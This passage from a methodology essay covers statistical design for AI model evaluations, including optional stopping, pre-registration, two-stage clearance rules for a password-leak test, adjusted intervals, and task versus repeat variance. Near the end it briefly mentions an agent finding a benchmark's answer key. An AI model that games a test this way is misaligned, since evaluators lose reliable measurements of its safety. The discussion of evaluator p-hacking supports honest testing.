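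Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for an unknown success rate, has one form when the sample size is fixed and another when sampling ends after a set number of successes. Suppose a password test yields two leaks in 60 trials. Under Jeffreys' prior, the posterior mean leak rate is 4.1% if the evaluator planned to run 60 trials and 3.3% if the evaluator planned to stop at the second leak. An analyst who uses this prior cannot consistently claim that the reason for stopping is irrelevant.

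The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rouder showed that posterior odds remain accurate under optional stopping when the prior is accurate. De Heide and Grünwald agreed, but showed that the odds can be inaccurate when the prior is chosen only for convenience, as it usually is. They also pointed out that some Bayes factors control false positives in the ordinary sense. If the hypothesis being tested is a single exact value, an evaluator who starts from equal odds and rejects it only when the odds against it reach 20 to 1 will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, however often they check the results.

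In the password test, a model that leaks in exactly 10% of trials has an average multiplier per trial of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1, which equals 1. The odds start at 1 and on average do not grow, so no more than one evaluation in 20 of such a model can reach 20 to 1. This protection makes the test longer. A model needs at least 32 clean trials to reach 20 to 1, and about 24 more for every leak.

None of this excuses unreported runs, because a Bayesian can ignore the reason for stopping but not the reason for leaving results out. Rouder's simulations used every observation up to the stopping point. If the evaluator may run five batches and report the first clean one, a clean report is almost certain for a model with a 1% leak rate and 47.7% likely for a model with a 10% rate. The report then gives a Bayes factor of about 2.1 in favor of the 1% rate, compared with 6.7 for a single planned batch.

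Evaluators who take the Bayesian position still need a written plan. Rouder himself suggested that researchers state their stopping protocol before collecting data. The plan also needs to fix the prior, because an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the results can change the posterior odds.

### When a rerun costs a dollar

Another objection comes from Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), whose *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them as arguing that pre-registration suits studies with high fixed costs, and that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". A reader who doubts the result can run the experiment again.

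Horton and colleagues recognise that researchers may try many prompts and report the one that works. In the 2026 version of their paper, they recommend publishing all the code and repeating each experiment with many variations of the prompt. In one experiment, they asked models whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, and had a model write ten versions about other goods and events and ten more meant to provoke different answers. Each of the three sets produced 2,400 responses.

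Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make pre-registration more necessary, because a registered plan restores some of the restraint that the cost of human participants used to impose. She compares AI experiments to meta-analyses, which pool published studies. Reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing, yet researchers now widely register meta-analyses because there are so many combinations of studies and outcomes to search through. Open code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but does not reveal earlier ones. It also leaves the checking to reviewers, who rarely have the time or budget.

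How well reruns expose a misleading result depends on what caused it. They are very good at exposing a lucky result. If an evaluator publishes a batch of 20 trials with no leaks from a model that leaks in 10% of trials, anyone who runs 200 more can expect about 20 leaks, and the chance of seeing none is below one in a billion. Reruns are poor at exposing a prompt that was selected because it gave the desired answer, since it will probably give that answer again. They don't help when outsiders lack access to the model or the tasks, or when a single run costs $20,000, as one did on Epoch AI's unsolved mathematical problems.

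The purpose of the work matters too. Horton and colleagues see their simulations mainly as a way to explore ideas before testing them on people, and Vaccaro asks researchers only to label exploratory work, not to register it. That exemption does not cover an evaluator deciding whether to clear a model, because the evaluator is not exploring.

A more troubling form of the objection is that a researcher can run everything first and register afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, conclude that ordinary registration cannot protect studies that use a model already on the market. They propose registering the full procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried out before registering.

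The idea was tested on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, so the correct rate was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, about 73% of the configurations that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. In a registered test on a newly released model, six out of seven did not.

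These figures may overstate how well the method works. On the food task, a configuration counted as producing a false effect if the later day won at least 53% of 100 comparisons. Random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so some of the effects that disappeared may have been due to chance. The larger problem for evaluators is that they need a verdict on a particular model, and testing the next release cannot show whether this one leaks passwords.

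Vaccaro handles early runs by asking researchers to disclose them. On her registration template, they report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. They also confirm that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but the lie is then on record and others may discover it.

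The template also allows for studies that develop in stages. Researchers may register an initial design and rules for the later stages. In her example, if a model scores below 20% in a pilot, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it scores above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set. They must write these rules before the pilot.

Vaccaro's staged option commits the evaluator to a rule in advance, but she does not discuss correcting the error rate for repeated testing. Her example may not need a correction. If the pilot only shapes the design and the final test uses fresh data, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate. Under an escalation rule, the first batch usually counts towards the verdict, so an evaluator who uses the staged option to add samples also has to calculate the error rate of the whole procedure.

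Registering each stage separately is weaker than registering the rule that links them. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a system for regulating the emotional behaviour of AI agents, registered one stage on 10 June 2026 and unblinded its results the next day. On 20 June it registered an extension that added a fourth model, and it left the earlier results unchanged. The paper presents this as an answer to anyone who suspects that models were added until the count passed. Registering the stages separately does protect the first verdict from being edited. But the study registered the extension after the earlier results were known, and a reader cannot know whether it would have done so if those results had been different. The combined result therefore has no calculable error rate. It would have had one if the first plan had included a condition for adding the fourth model.

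## Writing a two-stage rule, step by step

Rules for adding a second batch come from factory inspection. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to protect buyers from bad lots with as little inspection as possible. They extended the method to a second sample in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). Under their double sampling procedure, an inspector tests a first sample, then accepts the lot if the sample contains at most c₁ defects and rejects it if the sample contains more than a higher limit, c₂. Otherwise, the inspector tests a second sample and accepts the lot only if the two samples together contain at most c₂ defects.

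The first evaluator's rule for the password test has this form, with c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard specifically for rules with these two limits, *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2011), which it reissued in 2017 under a new number. In the standard's notation, the password rule is (20, 0, 2; 40, 1, 2). The first sample of 20 passes with 0 failures and fails with 2 or more. If there is exactly 1 failure, the evaluator takes a second sample of 40, and the two samples together pass with 1 failure in total and fail with 2 or more.

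An evaluator should recalculate a factory plan's error rates before using it, because the plan assumes a finite lot and an evaluator can keep running trials indefinitely. DoD's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a table from the US Department of Defense, is designed to give 90% confidence of rejecting lots with 10% or more defectives. For lots of 51 to 90 items, the inspector tests 21 items, then 21 more if exactly one is defective. The lot passes if it has at most one defect in total. A lot of 90 items with 9 defectives passes about 9% of the time, within the plan's 10% limit. A model that fails in 10% of trials would pass the same plan 13.7% of the time.

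### Choosing the threshold and the error rates

The evaluator begins the plan with the decision that depends on the result, which for the password test is whether to clear the model for use. The evaluator then chooses two failure rates. One is the threshold, the lowest rate at which clearing the model would be a mistake, here 10%. The other is a rate at which refusing to clear it would be a waste, here 1%. The plan needs both rates because no test of practical size can distinguish a model that fails 9.9% of the time from one that fails 10.1% of the time.

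Each rate needs a tolerable probability of error. Dodge and Romig built their lot-protection tables on a 10% chance of accepting a lot at the limit of tolerance, a value they had found useful in practice. When a lot failed, their inspectors checked every remaining piece and replaced the bad ones, so a wrong refusal only created extra work. An evaluator has no such remedy after refusing a good model, and may release a bad model to the public by clearing it. Evaluators should therefore base the acceptable error rates on the consequences of each mistake rather than take them from an inspection table.

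When a model's failure rate is between the two chosen rates, the verdict is largely a matter of chance. Under the 20-then-40 rule, a model that fails in 5% of trials has a 41% chance of being cleared. If that is unacceptable, the evaluator needs more trials or a different pair of rates.

### Sizing the first batch

If a clean first batch clears the model, its size sets a floor under the false-clearance rate. If the trials are independent, a model at the threshold p₀ has a clean batch of n₁ trials with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ¹, and no second stage can take that probability away. Keeping it below a tolerated rate α requires

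n₁ ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

For a threshold of 10%, the first batch needs at least 22 trials if the evaluator tolerates 10% false clearance, 29 for 5%, and 44 for 1%. The first batch must be somewhat larger than these minimums because the second stage gives a bad model another way to clear. An evaluator who chooses 20 trials accepts a false-clearance rate of at least 12.2%.

### Deciding which results escalate

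Every possible count in the first batch must lead to exactly one action: clear, refuse or escalate.

Escalation is worthwhile only when a second batch could plausibly reverse the first result. Suppose the evaluator also ran 40 more trials after two failures, and cleared the model if none of the 40 failed. This would clear only another 1.1% of models with a 1% failure rate, because such models rarely fail twice in 20 trials. It would also raise the false-clearance rate by 0.4 percentage points.

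The plan must also define what counts as a failure before the first trial. Otherwise, the evaluator could decide afterwards that a partial leak does not count, and so change the result from one failure to none.

### Sizing the second batch and judging the pooled data

Let p be the true failure rate. The model clears if the first batch is clean, or if it contains one failure and the next 40 trials are clean:

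P(clear) = (1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ × (1 − p)⁴⁰.

At a failure rate of 10%, this is 12.2% + 27.0% × 1.5% = 12.6%. At 1%, it is 81.8% + 16.5% × 66.9% = 92.8%.

The size of the second batch determines how well it separates the two models:

| Trials added after one failure, all of which must be clean | Model fails in 10% of trials | Model fails in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% clear | 96.7% clear |
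| 20 | 15.4% | 95.3% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 92.8% |
| 60 | 12.2% | 90.8% |

A bad model can too easily pass a small second batch, while a good model is more likely to fail again by chance in a large one. The evaluator picks a size at which the probabilities of these two errors meet the error rates in the plan.

The final criterion applies to all 60 trials together, so clearing a model after escalation requires at most one failure in 60. Some evaluators would rather discard a first batch that had one failure and run a new 20. If they clear the model when the new batch has no failures, they will report no failures in 20 trials after seeing one in 40, and the false-clearance rate will be 12.2% + 27.0% × 12.2%, or 15.4%.

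The difference matters because a failure outweighs many clean trials. A clean batch of 20 is 6.7 times as probable at a 1% failure rate as at 10%, but one failure in 40 trials is only 4.1 times as probable. The evidence is therefore weaker than it appears in the report, and 20 extra trials were not enough to make up for the failure. One failure in 60 trials is 28 times as probable, which is stronger evidence than a clean first batch.

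Discarding a batch also leaves no natural stopping point, whereas pooling keeps every failure in the count. If each new batch with a single failure can be discarded too, the false-clearance rate rises to 16.7%.

### Comparing the example with other plans

The numbers 20 and 40 are easy to follow, but other plans have lower error rates. ISO chooses the two sample sizes to keep both risks within stated limits while minimising the highest average number of items tested across quality levels. Its second samples are smaller than its first. One plan uses 26 items and then 16. Another, which limits the chance of accepting a 10% defect rate to 5%, uses 33 and then 17.

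| Rule | Most trials | Clears at 1% failure rate | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only, none may fail | 20 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 12.2% |
| 20, then 40 after one failure | 60 | 92.8% | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| 26, then 16 after one failure | 42 | 94.2% | 42.2% | 9.9% |
| 33, then 17 after one failure | 50 | 91.9% | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| 32, then 40 after one or two failures, at most two in all | 72 | 97.0% | 35.8% | 4.7% |

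The plan with 26 and 16 trials does better than the example at both 1% and 10%, and it has a lower maximum. But every model needs at least 26 trials instead of 20.

An evaluator might want both errors at 5% or less, which means clearing at least 95% of models that fail 1% of the time and at most 5% of models that fail 10% of the time. ISO's table has no such plan with a limit of one failure, and ISO advises users in that position to choose failure rates that are further apart. Another solution, shown in the last row of the table above, is to allow a second failure and run more trials.

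### The cap and the ambiguous result

The example's cap of 60 trials matters most when the second batch narrowly misses the passing criterion. A model with two failures in 60 trials has an observed failure rate of 3.3%, well below the threshold, so the evaluator will be tempted to run another batch. A third batch can be reasonable, but only if the plan already includes it, with its own criterion and a calculation of its effect on the error rates.

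The plan must therefore specify what happens if a model's data are still ambiguous at the cap. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to evaluate language models, notes that staged tests can abstain as well as accept, reject or escalate. For a safety decision, "not cleared" is the safer default because it keeps the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. The report should explain that "not cleared" does not mean the failure rate has been shown to exceed 10%. If the evaluator prefers a separate verdict of "undetermined", the plan must give it a practical consequence, such as keeping the existing restrictions on the model, so that people using the result are not left to decide for themselves what it means.

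Evaluators can save trials by stopping as soon as the verdict is certain, which ISO calls curtailed inspection. In the example, they would stop at the second failure in the first batch or the first failure in the second batch. Stopping early doesn't change the clearance probabilities, but it makes the estimate of the failure rate less precise. Evaluators should state in the plan whether they will stop early.

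The complete rule can be short:

> Run 20 trials. If none fails, the model clears. If two or more fail, it does not clear. If exactly one fails, run 40 more trials. If none of those 40 fails, the model clears. Complete each batch before judging it. Run no more than 60 trials. In any other case, including an unfinished batch, the model does not clear.

### Reporting the failure rate afterwards

A rule with good error rates can still produce a misleading estimate. Dodge and Romig pointed out that their procedure did not use the defects in a sample to estimate the quality of the lot. The inspector used the count only to decide what to do next. Evaluators usually want to publish a rate as well, and the obvious way to calculate it is to divide all failures by all trials.

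After the 20-then-40 rule, this raw rate averages 10.9% when the true rate is 10%, and 0.56% when it is 1%. The bias comes from the batches with one failure. If the evaluator always stopped at 20 trials, the raw rate would be correct on average. Escalation replaces an observed rate of 1/20, or 5%, with one that averages (1 + 40p)/60. The bias is therefore

P(one failure in 20) × (1 + 40p)/60 − P(one failure in 20) × 1/20 = P(one failure in 20) × ⅔ × (p − 0.05).

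If the true rate is above 5%, the extra trials pull a low observed rate up towards the true rate, but high rates from other batches are not corrected, so the average is too high. If the true rate is below 5%, the reverse happens and the average is too low. As a result, good models look better than they are and bad ones look worse.

These averages include evaluations that stopped at 20 trials. Among those that escalated, the bias is in the opposite direction. The raw rate averages 8.3% when the true rate is 10%, and 2.3% when the true rate is 1%. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) quotes statisticians who want to correct the bias for the stage at which a study stopped. They note that most corrections target the bias averaged over all stages and have little effect on the bias at a particular stage.

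The two aims can lead to very different estimates. Grayling and Mander (2020), in *Two-stage single-arm trials are rarely reported adequately*, give formulas for both in cancer trials that continue to a second stage if enough patients respond. Adapted to the password rule, the formula that removes the overall bias gives 5% after escalation whatever the second batch shows, because the rule escalates only when the first batch has 1 failure in 20. The formula that removes the bias among escalated evaluations uses only the second batch of 40 trials. If that batch has no failures, the two estimates are 5% and 0%, and neither is a sensible summary of one failure in 60 trials.

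An interval is more useful, provided that it accounts for the two-stage design. The ordinary exact interval is calculated as if the evaluator had planned all 60 trials from the start. An adjusted interval uses the probabilities of the results that the rule can produce. Its upper end is the failure rate above which a result at least this favourable would be improbable.

That requires a ranking of the possible results. The usual stagewise ranking puts a clean first batch ahead of a clearance after escalation. If the model clears with one failure in 60, the only more favourable result under this ranking is a clean first batch of 20. A model with a 16.9% failure rate would produce one of these two results 2.5% of the time, so 16.9% is the upper end of the 95% interval. The evaluator could instead rank one failure in 60 first, because it is stronger evidence than a clean batch of 20 for a 1% failure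 rate over a 10% rate. The upper end would then be 6.5%.

For a model with one failure in the first 20 trials and none in the next 40, the possible summaries are:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 1.7% |
| Estimate without overall bias | 5.0% |
| Estimate without bias among escalated evaluations | 0% |
| Ordinary exact 95% interval | 0.04% to 8.9% |
| Adjusted 95% interval, clean first batch ranked first | 0.13% to 16.9% |
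| Adjusted 95% interval, one failure in 60 ranked first | 0.14% to 6.5% |

Because the ranking matters so much, the evaluator must choose it before seeing the data. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II*, note that US drug regulators want trial teams to specify their interval method in advance. The stagewise ranking is the more cautious choice. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024) reports that other rankings sometimes fail to give a single unbroken interval. It also warns that exact methods for yes/no outcomes can produce intervals that are wider than necessary or that disagree with the verdict.

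A model can clear a 10% threshold even when its 95% interval reaches 16.9%, which may puzzle readers. This happens because the rule allows a 12.6% chance of false clearance, while a 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end. A one-sided upper limit with 87.4% confidence, which matches the rule, is exactly 10% for this result.

Pilditch's Bayesian approach needs no ranking, because the stopping rule does not affect the posterior. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, one failure in 60 gives a 95% interval from 0.4% to 8.8%.

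Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the report should give the counts for each batch, the rule and its error rates, and the interval. It can also give the raw rate if this is labelled as unadjusted. Medical researchers often leave such details out. Grayling and Mander reviewed 425 reports of two-stage cancer trials and found that researchers stated they had adjusted the estimate in 1.2% of them and the interval in 2.1%. Only 55% of the reports included the final criterion, so readers of the others could not check the verdict against the plan.

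### Thresholds for comparing two models

To decide which of two models is better, the evaluator tests the difference in their scores at each look. The test statistic z is the difference divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. With two looks, the threshold has to be higher at one or both.

The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, which is about 2.18 for two evenly spaced looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a very strict threshold at the first look and a nearly ordinary one at the last, about 2.80 and 1.98. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

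Suppose the evaluator plans 200 tasks with a look after 100, and the difference between the models on each task has the variance of 1/9 that Miller assumed. One model must then lead by the following margins:

| | One test at the end | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead needed after 100 tasks | no test | 7.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Lead needed after 200 tasks | 4.6 points | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |

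Pocock's thresholds suit an evaluator who expects a large difference and wants to stop early. Their drawback is a stricter final test. A lead of 4.9 points after 200 tasks would be significant in a single test but not under Pocock's rule, and the evaluator has to explain why. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds rarely stop an evaluation early, but they leave the final test almost unchanged. They are the better default when the evaluator can run all 200 tasks and wants the early look only to catch a very large difference. They also guard against declaring a winner on a small sample, where a significant lead is likely to be exaggerated.

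The choice of thresholds can decide whether a study continues. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in people with multiple sclerosis, which used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds of 2.797 and 1.977. At the first look, with 198 patients, z was 2.540, below the first threshold, so the trial continued. Under Pocock's threshold, it would have stopped there. At the final analysis z was 2.718, so the trial still found a benefit.

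In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to data from a leaderboard of 206 AI models that process images and text. They list three assumptions: the observations are independent, the test statistic is roughly normal, and the evaluator has fixed the number of looks in advance. The normal approximation is poor for small pass/fail batches, so an evaluator with 20 trials should add up exact probabilities, as in the password example. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs of models. Pocock's threshold covers repeated looks at one pair, but an evaluator who ranks ten models makes 45 comparisons.

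### Changing the size of the second batch

So far the plan has fixed the size of the second batch in advance. With sample-size re-estimation, evaluators choose that size after the first look, for example by running more tasks if the difference is smaller than expected. This is attractive because they often have to guess how large the difference will be when they write the plan.

If the evaluator chooses the size of the second batch after seeing the first and then pools the data as usual, the false-positive rate can rise even without a test at the first look. The size of the second batch determines how much weight the first one keeps, so the evaluator can add a few tasks to preserve most of a lucky lead or many to dilute an unlucky result. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that model A is better than another model, but the two are in fact equal. A pooled test at the usual threshold should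 wrongly favour A 2.5% of the time. If the evaluator always picks the most advantageous size, including no second batch when the first is already significant, the rate rises to 6.2%. A well-meaning evaluator will not reach that maximum, but the usual threshold no longer guarantees 2.5%.

One correction is to fix the weights of the two batches in the plan. The evaluator calculates a separate statistic for each batch, z₁ and z₂, and combines them as

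z = √w × z₁ + √(1 − w) × z₂,

where w is the share of the total sample that the plan gave to the first batch. If the models are equal, z₂ has the same distribution whatever the size of the second batch, so the planned thresholds remain valid. The price is that tasks no longer count equally. If the plan was for two batches of 100 and the evaluator enlarges the second to 300, each task in it has about 58% of the weight of a task in the first.

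For pass/fail data, Grayling and Mander describe a method by Stefan Englert and Meinhard Kieser that limits the chance of a false clearance given the results so far. After one failure in 20, a model at the threshold has a 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.48%, chance of clearing under the password rule. Any replacement for the second batch must keep that chance at 1.48% or less. Suppose the budget now covers only 30 more trials. A model at the threshold has a 4.2% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure, which is above the limit, so the model being tested cannot clear even with a clean batch. If the budget covers 60 trials, the criterion may allow one failure, because a model at the threshold has a 1.38% chance of failing at most once in 60. The overall false-clearance rate is then 12.5%, still within the original 12.6%, and a model with a 1% failure rate clears 96.3% of the time instead of 92.8%.

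Departures of this kind are common. Of the 348 cancer trials that Grayling and Mander could check, only 99 analysed the planned number of patients. Under this method, the evaluator may choose the new size after seeing the first batch, but must fix the new size and criterion before the second batch begins. An evaluator who extends the second batch after seeing some of its results has taken another look, so the 1.48% limit no longer applies.

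## Choosing what to add: new tasks, repeats or neither

An escalation rule that calls for 40 more trials must also state which tasks those trials will use. The evaluator can add new tasks, repeat the old ones, or do both. Repeats reduce the uncertainty from the model's inconsistency on a given task, but not the uncertainty from having tested only some of the tasks that matter.

### Variance between and within tasks

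Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and runs K trials of each. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the mean score is

Var = B/n + W/(nK).

B is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate. W is the average variance within tasks. A task with success rate p has a within-task variance of p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and highest if it succeeds half the time. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second.

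Imagine a model that always solves 40% of the tasks in some population, never solves another 40%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Its average score is 50%, B is 0.20 and W is 0.05. The 95% intervals are:

| Design | Trials | Margin for all similar tasks | Margin for the tested tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | ±9.8 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | ±9.0 | ±2.0 |
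| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,000 | ±8.9 | ±1.4 |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | ±6.4 | ±1.4 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.4 |

An evaluator who has run 100 tasks five times each, with a margin of 9.0 points, could use another 500 trials to repeat those tasks or to add new ones. Doubling the repeats would narrow the margin to 8.9 points, while doubling the tasks would narrow it to 6.4. Even unlimited repeats of the first 100 tasks would leave a margin of 8.8 points.

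The last column applies when the evaluator cares only about the tasks tested. B then drops out of the formula, and repeats are as good as new tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the tasks tested, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of tasks they represent. The paper estimates generalized accuracy for 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The plan should therefore state which of the two the verdict is about.

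A common mistake is to treat all 500 trials as independent. In the example, this gives a margin of 4.4 points, about half the correct margin for similar tasks and more than twice the correct margin for the tested tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this size in real data from 16 models, each run five times on 99 programming problems. For the typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

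Repeats helped little in that study because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues warn that these limits apply to one benchmark at a low temperature, and that repeats would help more on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs per task cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

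Repeats may also help more in agent evaluations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reported standard deviations above 1.5 points between single runs of a 500-task benchmark. If tasks are independent, that implies a W of at least 0.11, more than twice the value in the example above, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at least a quarter.

An evaluator can't tell from the average score which kind of variance dominates. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. On problems about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. An evaluator adding trials would gain more from new questions in the first set, and relatively more from repeats in the second.

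Comparing two models on the same tasks also makes repeats more useful, because any difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out in the difference between their scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Cost can change the choice. If trials cost the same and new tasks are free, the best design for generalized accuracy is one run of each task. But somebody has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues give the most precise number of repeats for a fixed budget as

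K = √(W × cost of a new task / (B × cost of a trial)).

In the example, five runs per task would be best if a new task cost as much as 100 trials. The evaluator needs at least two runs per task to estimate W, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three. The first batch can serve as that pilot if the plan includes the formula for dividing up the second batch.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to divide a fixed budget, using disagreements between runs of the same task to limit the estimated error. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

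### Related tasks as clusters

New tasks help less when they resemble the old ones. If an evaluator writes ten questions about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and it carries less information than ten unrelated questions.

Miller corrects the standard error by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

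SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

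For clusters of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Suppose an evaluator has 20 basic tasks, writes ten variants of each, and finds a correlation of 0.5. The 200 variants give about as much precision as 36 independent tasks. Ten more variants of each basic task would raise that number only to 38, while 20 new basic tasks with ten variants each would raise it to 73.

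Clustering can also make a two-stage rule's calculated error rates wrong. The password test's 12.2% chance of a clean first batch at a 10% leak rate assumes independent trials. Suppose instead that one prompt in ten always makes the model leak and the others never do. The leak rate is still 10%, and a batch of 20 different prompts is clean 12.2% of the time. That chance rises to 66% with four prompts run five times each, and to 90% with a single prompt run 20 times. The plan should therefore specify how many different prompts each batch will use.

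### When neither tasks nor repeats help

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a part of the set-up that the evaluator has not varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the best first use of the budget. Once all 200 available questions were in use, adding questions could reduce the error no further, and the proposed method then varied the prompt's wording.

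Agents add a further source of uncertainty in the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranked models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, their measure becomes

reliability = M / (M + S/a),

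where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and a is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks has dropped out. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, and even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

The choice of what to add also depends on the claim being made. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each with a fixed scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. An evaluator deciding whether to clear one system for release can therefore keep its scaffold fixed and add tasks, but one making a claim about the underlying model needs more scaffolds. For rankings across different kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability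 from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Keeping both stages comparable

Evaluators can pool two batches only if both measure the same thing. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the network attack in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. Pooling them would give 9 of 20, or 45%, with a narrower interval than either result alone, but 45% might not be the success rate of either version.

Changing the token budget can have an even larger effect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens to solve mathematics problems. Among the problems that each model did not solve almost immediately, the share solved by Ministral-3 rose from 0% to 79% as the budget grew, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12%. A larger budget in the second batch would therefore have raised Ministral-3's pooled result substantially and left Gemma-4's almost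 unchanged. Zhou and colleagues excluded two systems from their summary figures partly because the output budget had differed between halves of the benchmark.

The computers that run the tasks can also change, which is less obvious. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that how these computers are configured can move scores on agentic coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models.

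A new grader can change the verdict even if the model stays the same. Suppose the evaluator grades the second batch of the password test with a new automatic grader that misses half of all leaks. A model that leaks in 10% of trials then appears to leak in only 5% of that batch. Its chance of getting through 40 trials without a recorded leak rises from 1.5% to 12.9%, and its overall chance of clearing rises from 12.6% to 15.6%. Evaluators can correct this by keeping the transcripts and grading both batches with the same grader. If the model version, prompt or token budget has changed, they have to rerun the first batch.

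Comparing the two batches' scores is a poor way to detect such changes. Small batches differ widely by chance, and the escalation rule makes a difference more likely by selecting particular first results. Under the password rule, every escalated first batch has an observed leak rate of exactly 5%, while the second batch's rate matches the model's true rate on average. The plan should instead list the settings that must stay fixed, including the exact model version, and say what happens if one changes. If the developer withdraws that version between batches, the safest rule is that the model does not clear and the new version needs its own evaluation.

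### Invalid trials

Some trials produce no usable score, for example because a server fails, the model returns nothing or the agent finds the answer key. The evaluator can score such a trial as a failure, replace it or leave it out. An evaluator who decides this after seeing the results can pick the option that gives the verdict they prefer.

Replacing invalid trials can favour the model. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, warns that inputs that trigger a bug in the agent may get more attempts than others, and so a higher chance of success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes in 20%. The reported success rate is 62.5% if the evaluator reruns every crash until the agent finishes, but 50% if crashes count as failures. The 50% figure is more useful when the agent causes the crashes, because users would encounter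 them too. Replacing a trial is reasonable when the fault, such as a power cut, has nothing to do with the model or the task.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar distinction. They scored a response without usable code as a failure. If a model returned no response to five requests for the same problem, they dropped that problem for every model. Dropping these problems changed the scores by at most 0.72 points.

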